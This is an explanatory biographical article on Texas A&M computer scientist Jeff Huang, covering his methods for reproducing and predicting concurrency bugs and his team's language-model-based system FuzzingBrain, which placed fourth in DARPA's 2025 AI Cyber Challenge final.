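# Jeff Huang: from concurrency bugs to AI systems that find and patch software flaws

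## Who is Jeff Huang, and how did his career run?

Jeff Huang is a professor of computer science and engineering at Texas A&M University. He became known for methods of finding and reproducing concurrency bugs, which appear only when parts of a program running at the same time run their steps in a certain order. More recently he led All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, a team that built a system on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to find and patch security flaws without human help. The team placed fourth in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest organized by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

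Jeff Huang is sometimes confused with a Brown University computer scientist of the same name, who studies human-computer interaction and received his doctorate from the University of Washington in 2013. Several of the Texas Huang's co-authors, including Jianwei Huang and Heqing Huang, also share his surname.

### Education and posts

Huang studied electrical engineering in China, at the National University of Defense Technology, and received his bachelor's degree in 2008. He then did a doctorate in computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, supervised by Charles Zhang. He finished in 2012 with the thesis "Effective Methods for Debugging Concurrent Software", according to Texas A&M Engineering's announcement of his hiring. His best-known paper with Zhang from this period is CLAP (2013), written with Julian Dolby, on reproducing concurrency failures.

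He spent 2013 and 2014 as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He worked there with Grigore Rosu on runtime verification, which is checking a program's behavior while it runs. In 2014, he, Rosu and Patrick Meredith published a method for detecting data races, a common kind of concurrency bug.

Texas A&M hired him as an assistant professor that fall. He was promoted to associate professor between July 2019, when a Texas A&M Engineering news item still listed him as an assistant professor, and September, when Texas A&M Engineering's *Huang receives Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Young Faculty Award* (2019) used the new title. He was still an associate professor in October 2024 (Texas A&M Engineering, 2024). His current university profile lists him as a full professor, as does SPLASH's *Jeff Huang*, his page on the website of a programming conference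 held in October 2026, so his second promotion came between October 2024 and October 2026.

At Texas A&M his main co-authors on concurrency were his own students. Bozhen Liu wrote a 2018 paper with him on fast concurrency debugging, and Peiming Liu and Yanze Li joined the two of them for a 2021 paper on race detection. His AIxCC team was a different group. When it qualified for the final, its other members were the students Ze Sheng and Neha Manghnani, Heqing Huang of City University of Hong Kong, and an industry expert (Texas A&M Engineering, *Texas A&M team advances to DARPA AIxCC finals*, 2024). *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the finished system. Its eight authors include Qingxiao Xu, Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London, and Guofei Gu, who runs the SUCCESS Lab, a security group at Texas A&M. Jeff Huang is the only one of the eight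 who also wrote any of the concurrency papers mentioned above. In its news post on the result, the SUCCESS Lab named him as the team's leader and gave particular credit to him and the students.

### Honors

The table follows the list on his Texas A&M Engineering profile. ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, and SIGSOFT is its software engineering group. PLDI (Programming Language Design and Implementation) is a leading conference on programming languages.

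| Year | Honor | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | ACM SIGSOFT Outstanding Doctoral Dissertation Award | A doctoral thesis in software engineering |
| 2013 | PLDI Distinguished Paper Award | A standout paper at that year's conference |
| 2015, 2018 | Google Faculty Research Award | A research proposal (funding) |
| 2016 | CAREER Award of the National Science Foundation | An early-career plan that joins research and teaching (funding) |
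| 2018 | Facebook Research Award | A research proposal (funding) |
| 2018 | Mozilla Research Award | A research proposal (funding) |
| 2019 | ACM SIGSOFT Early Career Researcher Award | A young researcher's work as a whole |
| 2019 | DARPA Young Faculty Award | A promising researcher in a junior post (funding) |
| 2022, 2023 | ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award | A standout paper at a software engineering conference |

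The profile lists the paper prizes without the titles of the winning papers. The 2013 winner was very probably CLAP, the only PLDI paper from that year among the publications he selected for the page. The selection stops at 2021, so it doesn't help identify the 2022 and 2023 winners.

The early career award is probably the best measure of Huang's standing among software engineers. It goes to one person who graduated within the previous seven years, so Huang, who received his doctorate in 2012, won it in about his last year of eligibility. SIGSOFT gave it to him for his work on the theory and practice of debugging and verifying concurrent programs. His Facebook grant, one of five the company made for "continuous reasoning", also supported work on concurrency, in this case an analysis that works on the differences between versions of a program.

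The DARPA award had little to do with concurrency. The agency uses its Young Faculty program to find rising researchers and acquaint them with the Defense Department's needs. Huang's winning project, SmartScript, aimed to catch errors in scripts written in languages such as Python and JavaScript. Conventional checkers apply fixed rules to the structure of code and ignore the words in it, so they can miss errors that a human reader would notice, such as a variable called "height" that holds somebody's name. Huang proposed to use those words to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. He brought in Ruihong Huang, a specialist in natural language processing at the same university. In 2019 he was also working on a tool to help people write correct and secure code, which he called a virtual expert pair programmer. So his interest in applying machine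 learning to the text of programs predates the AIxCC final by at least six years, although a classifier trained for one task is very different from the general language models his team used there.

### Coderrect and Sec3

Huang has also been involved in a company, Coderrect Inc. of College Station, Texas. By November 2020, Bradley Swain, a member of Huang's group, listed it as a second affiliation. *OpenRace* (Swain, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists all seven of its authors under Coderrect, including Huang, Bozhen Liu, Peiming Liu and Yanze Li. OpenRace is a free framework for building race detectors, which Swain and colleagues began as a redesign of the company's closed-source product.

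Coderrect now does business as Sec3, the name on its GitHub page. It checks the security of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The Block's *Blockchain security firm Sec3 raises $10 million in seed funding* (2023) reports that the firm was previously called Soteria, had 15 staff, and worked only with projects on the Solana blockchain. The funding round had closed in April 2022, about nine months before the announcement.

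Huang's role as a founder of the firm is slightly less certain than secondary profiles suggest. The Block names only one co-founder, company president Chris Wang. But Samani (2023), whose firm Multicoin Capital led the investment, names Wang and a Jeff Huang as the founders in *Full Stack, Decentralized Security*. He also lists a tenured Texas A&M professor on the team, without saying that this is the same man. The Coderrect affiliation on the OpenRace paper strongly suggests that it is. X-Ray, one of Sec3's first products, is also close to his research, since it looks for flaws by analyzing a contract's code.

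### The ideas behind the work

A thread is a sequence of steps that a program carries out alongside other such sequences. The threads of one program share its memory, which can cause errors. Suppose two people sell tickets at a fair and keep the running total on one whiteboard. Both read 41, and then each sells a ticket, adds one and writes 42. They have sold two tickets, but the total has gone up by one. The sellers seldom read the board at the same moment, so the count is usually right, and a supervisor who watches for an hour may well see nothing wrong. A thread that adds one to a number in memory also reads the old value, computes the new one and writes it back, and another thread can read or change the number before it finishes.

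That collision is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing forces an order between the accesses. The usual fix is a lock, which works as if the fair had a single marker pen and a rule that nobody may read the total without holding it. Programmers forget locks or put them in the wrong place, and the resulting failure may not recur when they try to reproduce it. The OpenRace paper mentions developers who spend weeks or even months tracing one race to its cause.

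Some concurrency bugs are not data races in this strict sense. *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*, a talk by Huang, Sheng and colleagues about the AIxCC competition, describes one in their team's own system. The system tried several strategies in parallel to produce an input that would crash the target program. The strategies saved their attempts in the same folder under the same file name, so a failed attempt could overwrite a successful one just before the system submitted it. The threads were colliding over files rather than memory, but the mistake was the same as in the ticket-seller example.

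Researchers look for such bugs with two main forms of program analysis. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what it does, while static analysis examines the code without running it. *OMPRacer*, a paper by Swain, Li and colleagues on a race detector from Huang's group, uses a loop of ten rounds to show why the difference matters for races. The first two rounds both write to the same place in memory. If the computer divides the rounds between two threads, the first thread runs rounds one to five and makes both writes in turn, so there is no race. The same can hold with up to nine threads. With ten, each round gets its own thread and the two writes collide. A developer could test this program with a dynamic tool on a small machine for years and find nothing, then move it to a larger machine and start getting wrong results.

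A static tool can find that race on any machine, because it considers how the rounds might be divided, not only how they were divided in one run. It can also examine code that runs only on unusual inputs. But it works with an approximation of the program's behavior, which can include things the program never does, so static tools tend to raise more false alarms than dynamic ones. Someone then has to check each warning by hand. Much of the research on race detection, including Huang's, aims to cover more code and more possible runs without producing too many false alarms.

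Fuzzing is a form of dynamic analysis that deals with the input problem by feeding a program very large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes and other failures. Northwestern Engineering's *Pioneering an AI-driven Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis* describes it as a way to find coding errors and security vulnerabilities. Fuzzing varies the input, whereas a search for concurrency bugs often has to hold the input fixed and vary the order in which the threads execute their steps.

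A fuzzer needs a harness and a sanitizer. Much of the software worth testing is a library, a collection of functions for other programs to use, and has no entry point of its own for the fuzzer's input. So a developer writes a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the code under test, such as a function that opens an image file. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler builds into the program. Without one, many serious errors go unnoticed. For example, a program that reads slightly past the end of a block of memory will often keep running with whatever it finds there. A sanitizer stops the program immediately and reports the error.

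Different sanitizers catch different mistakes, so Huang's team built every harness three times for the competition. One version checked for access to memory outside the permitted area, one for use of memory the program had never written to, and one for operations whose result the programming language leaves undefined. A fuzzer still cannot reach code that no harness calls, and it is poor at finding logical flaws, such as a login check that lets in the wrong user without any memory error.

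## What did he contribute to finding concurrency bugs?

Even a short concurrent program can execute its operations in an enormous number of orders. If n threads each make k accesses to shared memory, those accesses can interleave in (nk)!/(k!)^n ways. For four threads with four accesses each, that is over 60 million. Real servers make millions of accesses, and the tester usually can't control the order in which they happen.

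A concurrency failure may never recur, and the bug that caused it can be hard to fix. *Debugging Concurrent Software* (Huang and Zhang, 2016) cites studies in which 39% of patches for concurrency bugs in operating systems were wrong, and a correct fix took more than two months on average.

Huang's best-known methods use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, for much of this problem. They give each event in a run, such as a read, a write or a lock acquisition, an integer "order variable" for its position in a possible ordering. If O3 is less than O6, event 3 comes before event 6. The methods express the rules of the program and the machine as constraints on these integers, and any solution is an order the threads could follow.

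### Rebuilding a failure

The direct way to reproduce a concurrency failure is to record the order in which threads access shared memory and enforce that order when the program runs again. LEAP, an earlier tool by Huang and Zhang, did this for Java by listing the threads that accessed each shared variable, in order. Keeping those lists accurate required extra locking, which could slow programs with heavy sharing more than sixfold. The locks could also hide the bug by preventing the order that caused it.

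*CLAP*, by Huang, Zhang and Dolby, logs only which way each thread goes at each branch in the code, and doesn't record the order of operations across threads. Afterwards, it steps through each thread's path again, with a symbol in place of each value read from shared memory. It then writes constraints that require every branch to match the log and the same failure to occur. Further constraints match each read with the latest write to the same location and enforce the rules for locks, thread creation and the processor's memory.

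The solver can infer much of the order from the paths alone. If y starts at 0 and thread 1 took a branch that requires y to be positive, thread 1 must have read y after another thread wrote a positive value to it. The solver uses many such clues to work out an order for all the shared accesses, and a scheduler then makes the threads follow it. This order may differ from the original, which can be an advantage because CLAP can look first for a failing order with no forced switches between threads, then for one with a single switch, and so on. The programmer then gets the simplest version of the failure to study.

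Huang and colleagues tried CLAP on 11 C and C++ programs with known or planted bugs, and it reproduced all 11 failures. One was a crash in the Apache web server, in a run with 28 threads and 6.8 million instructions. CLAP took about 13 minutes to build some ten million constraints and another six to solve them. The order it found had three forced switches. Recording with CLAP slowed Apache by 19%, compared with 34% for LEAP. Across the programs where they measured slowdown, it ranged from 9.3% to 269% for CLAP and from 21% to almost 4,300% for LEAP.

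The researchers had already triggered the failures used in these tests, typically by inserting delays at key points and running the program many times, so the results are little guide to how often CLAP would catch a rare bug in normal use. CLAP also assumes that the program's input stays the same, and a very long run can produce more constraints than the solver can handle in reasonable time. The worst case was racey, a small benchmark full of intentional races. Its solution had 276 switches and took 38 minutes to find, and a parallel version of the solver, usually much faster, found nothing in two hours. Wang, Wu and colleagues, including Huang, later addressed this problem in *Using Local Clocks to Reproduce Concurrency Bugs* by recording timestamps from each processor core's clock. The timestamps rule out many orders in advance, and they cut analysis time for CLAP and a similar system by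 about 85% or more.

### Predicting a race from a run without one

CLAP is useful only after a failure. In 2014, Huang published a predictive analysis method with Meredith and Rosu that takes a recorded run, which may have had no failure, and works out whether the same events in another order would contain a data race.

Conventional detectors often rely on a relation called happens-before. One event happens before another if the same thread performs them in that order, or if synchronization links them, as when one thread releases a lock and another then takes it. The detector reports a race when two conflicting accesses have no such chain between them. Consider this run, in which both variables start at 0 and thread 1 happens to go first:

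| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Write x | |
| 2. Take the lock | |
| 3. Set y to 1 | |
| 4. Release the lock | |
| | 5. Take the lock |
| | 6. Read y |
| | 7. Release the lock |
| | 8. Read x |

The lock creates a chain from event 1 through events 4 and 5 to event 8, so a happens-before detector reports nothing. But the chain exists only because thread 1 got the lock first. Huang, Meredith and Rosu (2014), in *Maximal Sound Predictive Race Detection with Control Flow Abstraction*, would express the question as follows:

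- **Program order:** O1 < O2 < O3 < O4 and O5 < O6 < O7 < O8.
- **Locking:** O4 < O5 or O7 < O2, because one thread must release the lock before the other takes it.
- **Race:** O8 − O1 = 1, which puts the write and the read of x side by side.

If thread 1 takes the lock first, events 2 to 7 all fall between the two accesses to x. So the solver has to swap the locked blocks, and it finds the order 5-6-7-1-8-2-3-4. This order satisfies every constraint and makes the accesses to x adjacent, so the race is real.

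In the new order, thread 2 reads 0 from y instead of 1, but this makes no difference because it reads x regardless of y's value. If the program instead let thread 2 read x only when y is 1, the trace would have a branch event just before event 8. For the thread to take the same branch, the method requires the reads before it to return the same values as in the recorded run. Event 6 must therefore return 1, so O3 < O6 and thread 1 must take the lock first. No order satisfies all the constraints, so the method correctly reports no race.

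The main new idea was to record branches. The method builds on a model by Serbanuta, Chen and Rosu (2012), which didn't record branches and so had to assume that any value a thread read could affect everything it did next. An earlier solver-based detector by Said and colleagues was even stricter, requiring every read in the trace to return its original value. Either approach would keep y at 1 in the first version of the example and miss the race.

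Huang and colleagues call their detector sound and maximal. "Sound" here means that every race it reports is real, although elsewhere in program analysis the word often means that a tool misses nothing. "Maximal" means that no other sound detector, given the same recorded trace, can find a race that this one misses. Both results assume sequential consistency, under which the steps of all the threads take effect one at a time and each thread's steps stay in program order. To prove maximality, they show that for any ordering their model excludes, some program can produce the recorded trace but never that ordering. A detector that relied on the ordering would be wrong about that program.

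The theorem is strong, but its scope is limited. The trace doesn't show which values a branch tested, so the method assumes the branch depended on everything the thread had already read. If thread 2 had tested some unrelated variable before reading x, the method would still require y to be 1 and would miss a real race. It also can't find races in code that the recorded run never reached.

The working tool, RVPredict, also gives up part of the theoretical guarantee to save time. It splits a long trace into windows, typically of 10,000 events, and misses races between accesses in different windows. It limits the solver to one minute for each suspicious pair, so it can also miss races that take longer to check. Neither shortcut creates false alarms.

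The researchers ran RVPredict and three other sound methods on the same traces from seven large Java systems. One of these, causally-precedes, refines happens-before so that it can ignore the order of two locked blocks if they share no conflicting accesses. The table shows how many races each method found.

| System | RVPredict | Said and colleagues | Causally-precedes | Happens-before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
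| FTPServer | 37 | 3 | 31 | 27 |
| Jigsaw | 15 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Derby | 118 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Sunflow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Xalan | 108 | 107 | 5 | 3 |
| Lusearch | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Eclipse | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **299** | **158** | **76** | **68** |

Two programs, Derby and Xalan, account for 211 races of RVPredict's total lead of 231 over happens-before. On three of the others, the gain is one race or none. The method of Said and colleagues reached a one-hour time limit on Derby, so its count of 15 races there is incomplete. RVPredict took about 30 minutes on Derby, compared with 23 seconds for happens-before, but about a minute or less on most of the other systems.

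Eleven of the races were previously unknown. Three were in Eclipse, a widely used programming environment, whose developers fixed them and adopted the tool for a related project, Virgo. The other eight came from a mistake in the Lusearch benchmark, whose developers had shared a class between threads despite a warning in the class's documentation. The company Runtime Verification later built *RV-Predict/C*, a detector for C, on the same method.

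Later research addressed the method's limits one at a time. Real traces often have gaps, such as when a program calls a library that the tool doesn't monitor. In *Precise and Maximal Race Detection from Incomplete Traces*, Huang and Rajagopalan treat a method with missing events as possible synchronization only if it can reach a suitable memory address, which prevents false alarms without discarding too many races. In *High-Coverage, Unbounded Sound Predictive Race Detection* (2018), Roemer, Genç and Bond presented Vindicator, which scans a full execution instead of windows. It uses a fast analysis that may raise false alarms, then checks the candidates. *Dependence Aware Unbounded Sound Predictive Race Detection* (2019) combined full executions with information about which data and branches an event depends on.

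Branches remain an obstacle even then, because a new order may make a thread take a path that isn't in the trace. *Tolerate Control Flow Changes for Sound Data Race Prediction* presents ToccRace, which can infer that some races would still occur despite such a change. Its tests included 427 traces of the MySQL database, totaling 3.4 terabytes. Such work doesn't refute the 2014 theorem, which covers only detectors that have no information beyond the trace.

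### Running each distinct behavior once

Prediction from one trace doesn't show what the program would do if a thread read a different value and took another branch. Finding out requires running the program again, which stateless model checking does systematically by controlling the scheduler and trying one order after another. If it finishes without finding an error, the program has none of the kind it checks for, at least on that input. The problem is again the number of orders, many of which lead to the same result.

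Huang (2015) introduced Maximal Causality Reduction (MCR) in *Stateless Model Checking Concurrent Programs with Maximal Causality Reduction*. MCR avoids redundant runs by looking at the values that reads return. After each run, it uses a solver to look for an order of operations in which at least one read returns a new value. The search ends when no such order exists.

In *Speeding Up Maximal Causality Reduction with Static Dependency Analysis* (2017), Jeff Huang and Shiyou Huang, also of Texas A&M, explain maximal causality reduction (MCR) with two variables, x and y, that start at 0. Thread 1 sets x to 1 and then reads y, while thread 2 sets y to 1 and then reads x. These four steps can happen in six orders. In the first run, thread 1 finishes before thread 2 starts, so thread 1 reads 0 and thread 2 reads 1. MCR then runs an order in which thread 1 reads 1, and another in which thread 2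 reads 0. After these three runs, neither read can return a new value.

The older technique, partial-order reduction, treats two orders as equivalent if they differ only in steps that don't conflict. It could also cover this example in three runs. The two methods differ when conflicting steps have no effect on any read. In *Systematic Concurrency Testing with Maximal Causality*, Luo, Huang and Rosu consider a program with no reads, in which one thread writes x twice and another writes y and then x. Partial-order reduction explores three orders because the writes to x conflict, while the value-based method runs the program once.

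On real code the saving can be very large. Luo and colleagues compared their closely related tool with the search strategy of CHESS, a well-known Microsoft tool, on nine Java programs. After they fixed the bug in a sorting program, CHESS's strategy needed 115,827 runs to explore it fully, while their tool needed 103. CHESS's count would have been higher without its usual limit of two forced switches per run. The gap was smaller for finding a bug. Their tool needed fewer runs on seven of the nine programs and slightly more on the other two. One program was too large for any of the methods to explore fully within the time limit.

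These figures count runs and leave out the time the solver needs between them. MCR has to keep a thread's earlier reads at their old values in case one of them determines whether a later event happens. In the worst case, the number of constraints grows with the cube of the trace's length. Huang and Huang analyzed the source code to find the reads that matter, which cut the constraints by 31.6% and the solving time by 27.8% on average. Total exploration time fell by 14% on Derby and 43% on a web crawler called WebLech, but hardly changed on small programs, because the analysis itself takes time.

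Luo and colleagues also write that their version can miss a program hang that occurs when two threads each hold a lock the other is waiting for. Their tool generates only orders in which every attempt to take a lock succeeds, so it can report that the search is complete without trying the order that causes the hang.

*Maximal Causality Reduction for TSO and PSO* (Huang and Huang, 2016) extended MCR to processors that can run memory operations out of program order. The slides for the paper give an example from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with a reported loss of $12 million in equipment. One thread creates an object holding a new position, and another waits for the object to appear and then checks its coordinates. If the processor makes the object visible before its coordinates, the second thread reads the wrong position, which no interleaving of the steps as written could produce.

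Other groups have since pursued the same goal while relying less on general solvers. In *Optimal Stateless Model Checking for Reads-From Equivalence under Sequential Consistency* (2019), Abdulla, Atig and colleagues grouped runs by which write supplies each read. This merges more orders than classical partial-order reduction does, though fewer than comparing values can. They also continue to develop the classical approach. *Parsimonious Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (2024) covers algorithms that explore exactly one run from each of the classical approach's equivalence classes. Which approach is faster depends on the program. MCR is faster when its solver takes less time than the runs it avoids would have taken.

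### Catching races while the code is being written

All these methods require running the program. Huang's group also developed static tools, which can report a race before anyone has tested the code. Using them during editing is difficult because a small change can affect distant code. A static race detector has to work out which memory each variable may refer to, and one new assignment can make two variables in different files refer to the same object. Deleting the assignment is harder to handle, since other statements may still make both variables refer to that object.

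D4 keeps its earlier results and recomputes only what an edit affects, spreading the work over several processors. Liu and Huang (2018) report in *D4* that after a change it finds data races and deadlocks within a tenth of a second on average, several orders of magnitude faster than rerunning the whole analysis. An earlier tool from the group, ECHO, had already responded that fast in 92% of cases, but according to Liu and Huang's slides it couldn't give instant feedback on large programs.

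A fast static detector can still raise false alarms, many of them about memory that threads never share. Suppose two threads run the same function and each creates its own buffer there. An analysis that doesn't distinguish the two calls treats the buffers as one shared buffer and reports a race. Analyzing every chain of function calls separately can avoid this mistake, but it is very slow for large programs.

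In 2021 Bozhen Liu, Huang and colleagues presented O2, a detector that tells such cases apart with less computation. It labels memory by its "origin", which combines the point where a thread or event handler starts with the data passed to it. The two buffers have different origins, so O2 avoids the false alarm. O2 treats event handlers, such as the code that responds to a tap on a phone screen, the same way as threads, so it can also find races between the two.

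## How did he come to AIxCC, and what did his team build?

Huang was publishing on security before O2 appeared. XRust (2020), which he wrote with Peiming Liu and Gang Zhao, is about securing programs that contain "unsafe" Rust. Rust's compiler rules out most memory errors, but programmers can get around some of its checks in code they mark as unsafe. VRust (2022) looks for vulnerabilities in smart contracts on Solana, the blockchain that Sec3 worked on. TransRacer (2023) applies the idea of a race to smart contracts, where the result can depend on the order of transactions. According to o2lab's *Latest Publications*, a page on the website of Huang's research group, TransRacer won a SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award. So did PUS (2022), a faster way to work out which memory each variable may refer to. These awards are very probably the 2022 and 2023 prizes listed on his university profile.

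His work on language models is more recent. The virtual pair programmer, his current project according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Huang receives early career award from Association for Computing Machinery* (2019), predates language models that could write much useful code. SGLang (2024) is about efficiently running programs built around language models. One of its 12 authors is named Jeff Huang, and since o2lab lists the paper, he is the Texas A&M professor. *LLMs in Software Security* (2025), a survey of how researchers use language models to detect vulnerabilities, came out in February 2025, after his team had qualified for the AIxCC final.

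These projects gave Huang relevant experience but don't explain why he entered. When Texas A&M Engineering announced the semifinal result, he spoke about the benefits for students, such as technical skills and practice at working under pressure, but gave no reason of his own for taking part.

### The semifinal and the rules of the final

Each AIxCC team had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), which finds and patches software flaws without human help. The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Seven of 42 teams advanced, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole competition. Huang's team was one of the seven, with a system that could find and patch flaws in programs such as the web server Nginx. The team received $2 million and had a year to prepare for the final.

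In the final, the organizers planted flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java. Some challenges, called full scans, covered a whole project and lasted 12 hours. Others, called delta scans, covered one change to the code and lasted six. A system could score in four ways:

- A proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that reproducibly triggers a flaw through a harness, earned up to two points.
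- A patch earned up to six.
- A correct verdict on a bug report that the organizers had sent out, which might be false, earned up to one.
- A "bundle" that correctly linked a PoV, a patch or a report about the same flaw earned up to seven, but a wrong link cost points.

PoVs, patches and verdicts were worth less the later a team submitted them, down to half their full value at the deadline. The organizers also tested each patch against every team's PoVs for that flaw, so a patch could fail if it blocked only the input its own system had found.

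### How FuzzingBrain V1 worked

The team called its system FuzzingBrain. The name is a little misleading, since the system did very little conventional fuzzing, and in a talk after the final the team labeled that part "minimal". Trail of Bits, a rival, called it the most "AI-forward" of the seven systems in *AIxCC finals*, a preview of the contest. Trail of Bits hadn't seen the code and relied on interviews such as CTF Radiooo's *all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain's AIxCC Final Submission* (2025), in which Huang, Sheng and Xu discussed their approach.

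FuzzingBrain consisted of four services. A web service received each challenge and divided up the work, a static analysis service provided information about the code, and a submission service handled communication with the organizers. Each of these ran as a single copy. The fourth, the worker service, ran on about 100 virtual machines with 32 to 192 processor cores each.

The web service first built every harness with each sanitizer in use, which turned the 17 harnesses of one project, Dropbear, into 51 programs. It then distributed the programs among the workers, which attacked them in parallel.

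Sheng and colleagues describe 23 strategies based on language models, ten for producing PoVs and 13 for patches. Each was a separate Python program, and most of the PoV strategies were variations on the same loop. For a delta scan, the basic version worked as follows:

1. The worker sent a model the code change and the source of the harness, with advice about the kinds of error that the sanitizer could detect.
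2. The model wrote a short Python script to create a test input.
3. The worker ran the script and passed the input to the harness.
4. If the sanitizer reported an error, the worker had a PoV and sent it to the submission service.
5. If not, it sent the model the harness's output and a summary of which functions and branches had run. The model then tried again.

Coverage, the summary of the code that had run, helped the model correct a specific mistake. For instance, if an early format check had rejected the input, the coverage would show that execution never got past that check. By default, the worker gave each model five attempts before switching to another. The team used several models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, partly because they tended to succeed on different kinds of flaw. A more advanced strategy asked for five inputs per attempt and tried different categories of flaw in turn.

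The worker put failed inputs in a folder shared with libFuzzer, a standard fuzzing tool, which could alter them slightly and try again. But in the three unscored exhibition rounds before the final, libFuzzer found only one or two PoVs, and the language models found nearly all the rest.

A full scan was harder because the model had no code change to start from, and a project can have thousands of functions, so the system relied on static analysis. Starting from a harness, the analysis service followed the calls and listed every function the harness could reach, which let the system ignore the rest of the code. Models then ranked these functions by how likely they were to contain a flaw. The service could also supply up to 20 chains of calls from the harness to a suspicious function, which showed the model what route its input had to take.

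This analysis was difficult on real projects. For C, the team used SVF, an existing analysis tool that often ran for over an hour or ran out of memory. The team cut down large files and stopped SVF after ten minutes. If it hadn't finished, the service returned an empty result.

Once a worker had a PoV, it started several patching strategies at once. A model picked out the functions that seemed responsible for the flaw and rewrote them in full, and ordinary software compared the old and new versions to produce the patch. According to the team's talk, models often got line numbers wrong when they wrote patches directly, and this method avoided that problem. The worker was then supposed to rebuild the program, check that the known PoVs no longer triggered the flaw, and run the project's own tests. If any step failed, the model received the error and tried again.

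FuzzingBrain could also patch a flaw it had failed to trigger. If half the time had passed without a PoV, it used a strategy called XPatch, which prompted models to fix the most suspicious functions. The rules allowed this. With no PoV to test the patch against, the system ran libFuzzer on the patched program for 60 seconds and accepted the patch if nothing crashed. This is weak evidence that a patch works, since a fuzzer may well miss an unfixed flaw in a minute. The team allowed at most three such patches per challenge.

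The choice of model made a big difference to the system's results. In their talk, Sheng and colleagues reported running the system with one model at a time on 19 delta scans. With GPT-4o it found 12 of the flaws and patched seven, while with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 it found 18 and patched all 19. The team also considered models whose weights anyone can download. In a test limited to locating 14 flaws in Nginx, the commercial model Gemini 2.0 Flash located 11. DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama located seven or eight, and the team decided against switching.

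### Fourth place

The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, during which no team could touch its system. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. FuzzingBrain found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. Other teams also found four of the six unknown flaws, according to *Our Key Achievements* on FuzzingBrain's own website.

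The team finished fourth with 153.70 points. The prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million went to the three teams above it.

Carney's DARPA slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, list the category scores before the penalty for inaccurate submissions is applied, while Zhang and colleagues list them after it.

| Category | Before penalty | After penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
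| PoVs | 54.81 | 52.3 |
| Patches | 77.60 | 68.8 |
| Verdicts on reports | 6.52 | 6.2 |
| Bundles | 28.28 | 26.4 |
| **Total** | **167.21** | **153.7** |

The result is good evidence that language models can find flaws that fuzzing misses. Zhang and colleagues ran a strong conventional fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws they studied, and it found 34. The finalists' systems found 22 of the remaining 29. Most of those systems combined language models with several improved forms of fuzzing, so it's hard to tell how much each technique contributed. FuzzingBrain used only basic parallel fuzzing besides its models, and it still found several flaws that the conventional fuzzer missed. It did particularly well on Java, with the second-highest PoV score.

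Its submissions were much less reliable, though. Only 53.77% of them were correct. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the penalty as a multiplier on the score for each challenge:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total of accurate and inaccurate ones. The formula penalizes occasional mistakes only slightly. A system loses almost nothing if it is right 90% of the time, 6.25% if it is right half the time, and about 32% if it is right a quarter of the time.

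FuzzingBrain lost 13.5 points, but would have lost only about 7.6 if it had been equally accurate on every challenge. The loss was larger because its errors were concentrated. Zhang and colleagues found bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. The table compares the top five teams. The share of correct submissions comes from Carney, and the other figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

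| Team | Final score | Correct submissions | Penalty | Correct patches | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 0.4 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 0.6 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 16.3 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 13.5 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 0.1 | 100% | $57,800 |

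Without the penalty, Theori would have finished second, but Huang's team would still have come fourth. Bad patches hurt the team more by failing to score than through the penalty. FuzzingBrain scored within two points of Trail of Bits and Theori on PoVs, but was more than 30 points behind each of them on patches and well behind both on bundles. Five of its 13 bundles were wrong, at least four of them because the patch didn't work.

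### What went wrong

After the final, the team discovered why FuzzingBrain had submitted so many bad patches. Its Go code started Python processes to handle the patching, and those processes crashed because one function call in the Python code lacked a parameter. The system carried on without reporting an error, so it submitted many patches that it had never tested against the known PoVs.

Zhang and colleagues instead say the system probably generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Both explanations may be right. A single machine could run 20 to 30 patching processes for one flaw, and without working checks, little stopped bad patches from reaching the submission service. That service limited ordinary patches to five per flaw, but five wrong patches are enough to ruin the accuracy on a challenge.

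In the second failure, FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day, according to the competition's logs, although it had done very well for the first three. The contest lasted almost six days, so it missed roughly the last third. Sheng and colleagues suspect a crash but can't identify the cause, because most of the system's own logs were lost when the temporary machines that stored them were recycled after the competition.

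The exhibition rounds had already exposed other faults, including two that Huang would have recognized from his research. In one round, the submission service froze after a few hours because of a deadlock, in which threads wait forever for locks that other threads hold. The team removed the locks and used a ready-made data structure that threads can share safely. The other fault was the file race described earlier, which led the system to submit false PoVs until the team gave each process its own file path.

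In another round, the team used up its OpenAI credits, largely on harnesses that couldn't reach the vulnerable code. For the final, it therefore limited how long the models could work on each harness. It also turned off the sanitizer for undefined operations and, on projects with more than ten harnesses, the one for uninitialized memory. These changes may have been too cautious. The team spent only about $12,200 of its $50,000 model budget, although the early halt must have kept that figure down. At least one planted flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, required the sanitizer for undefined operations, and only Trail of Bits handled it successfully.

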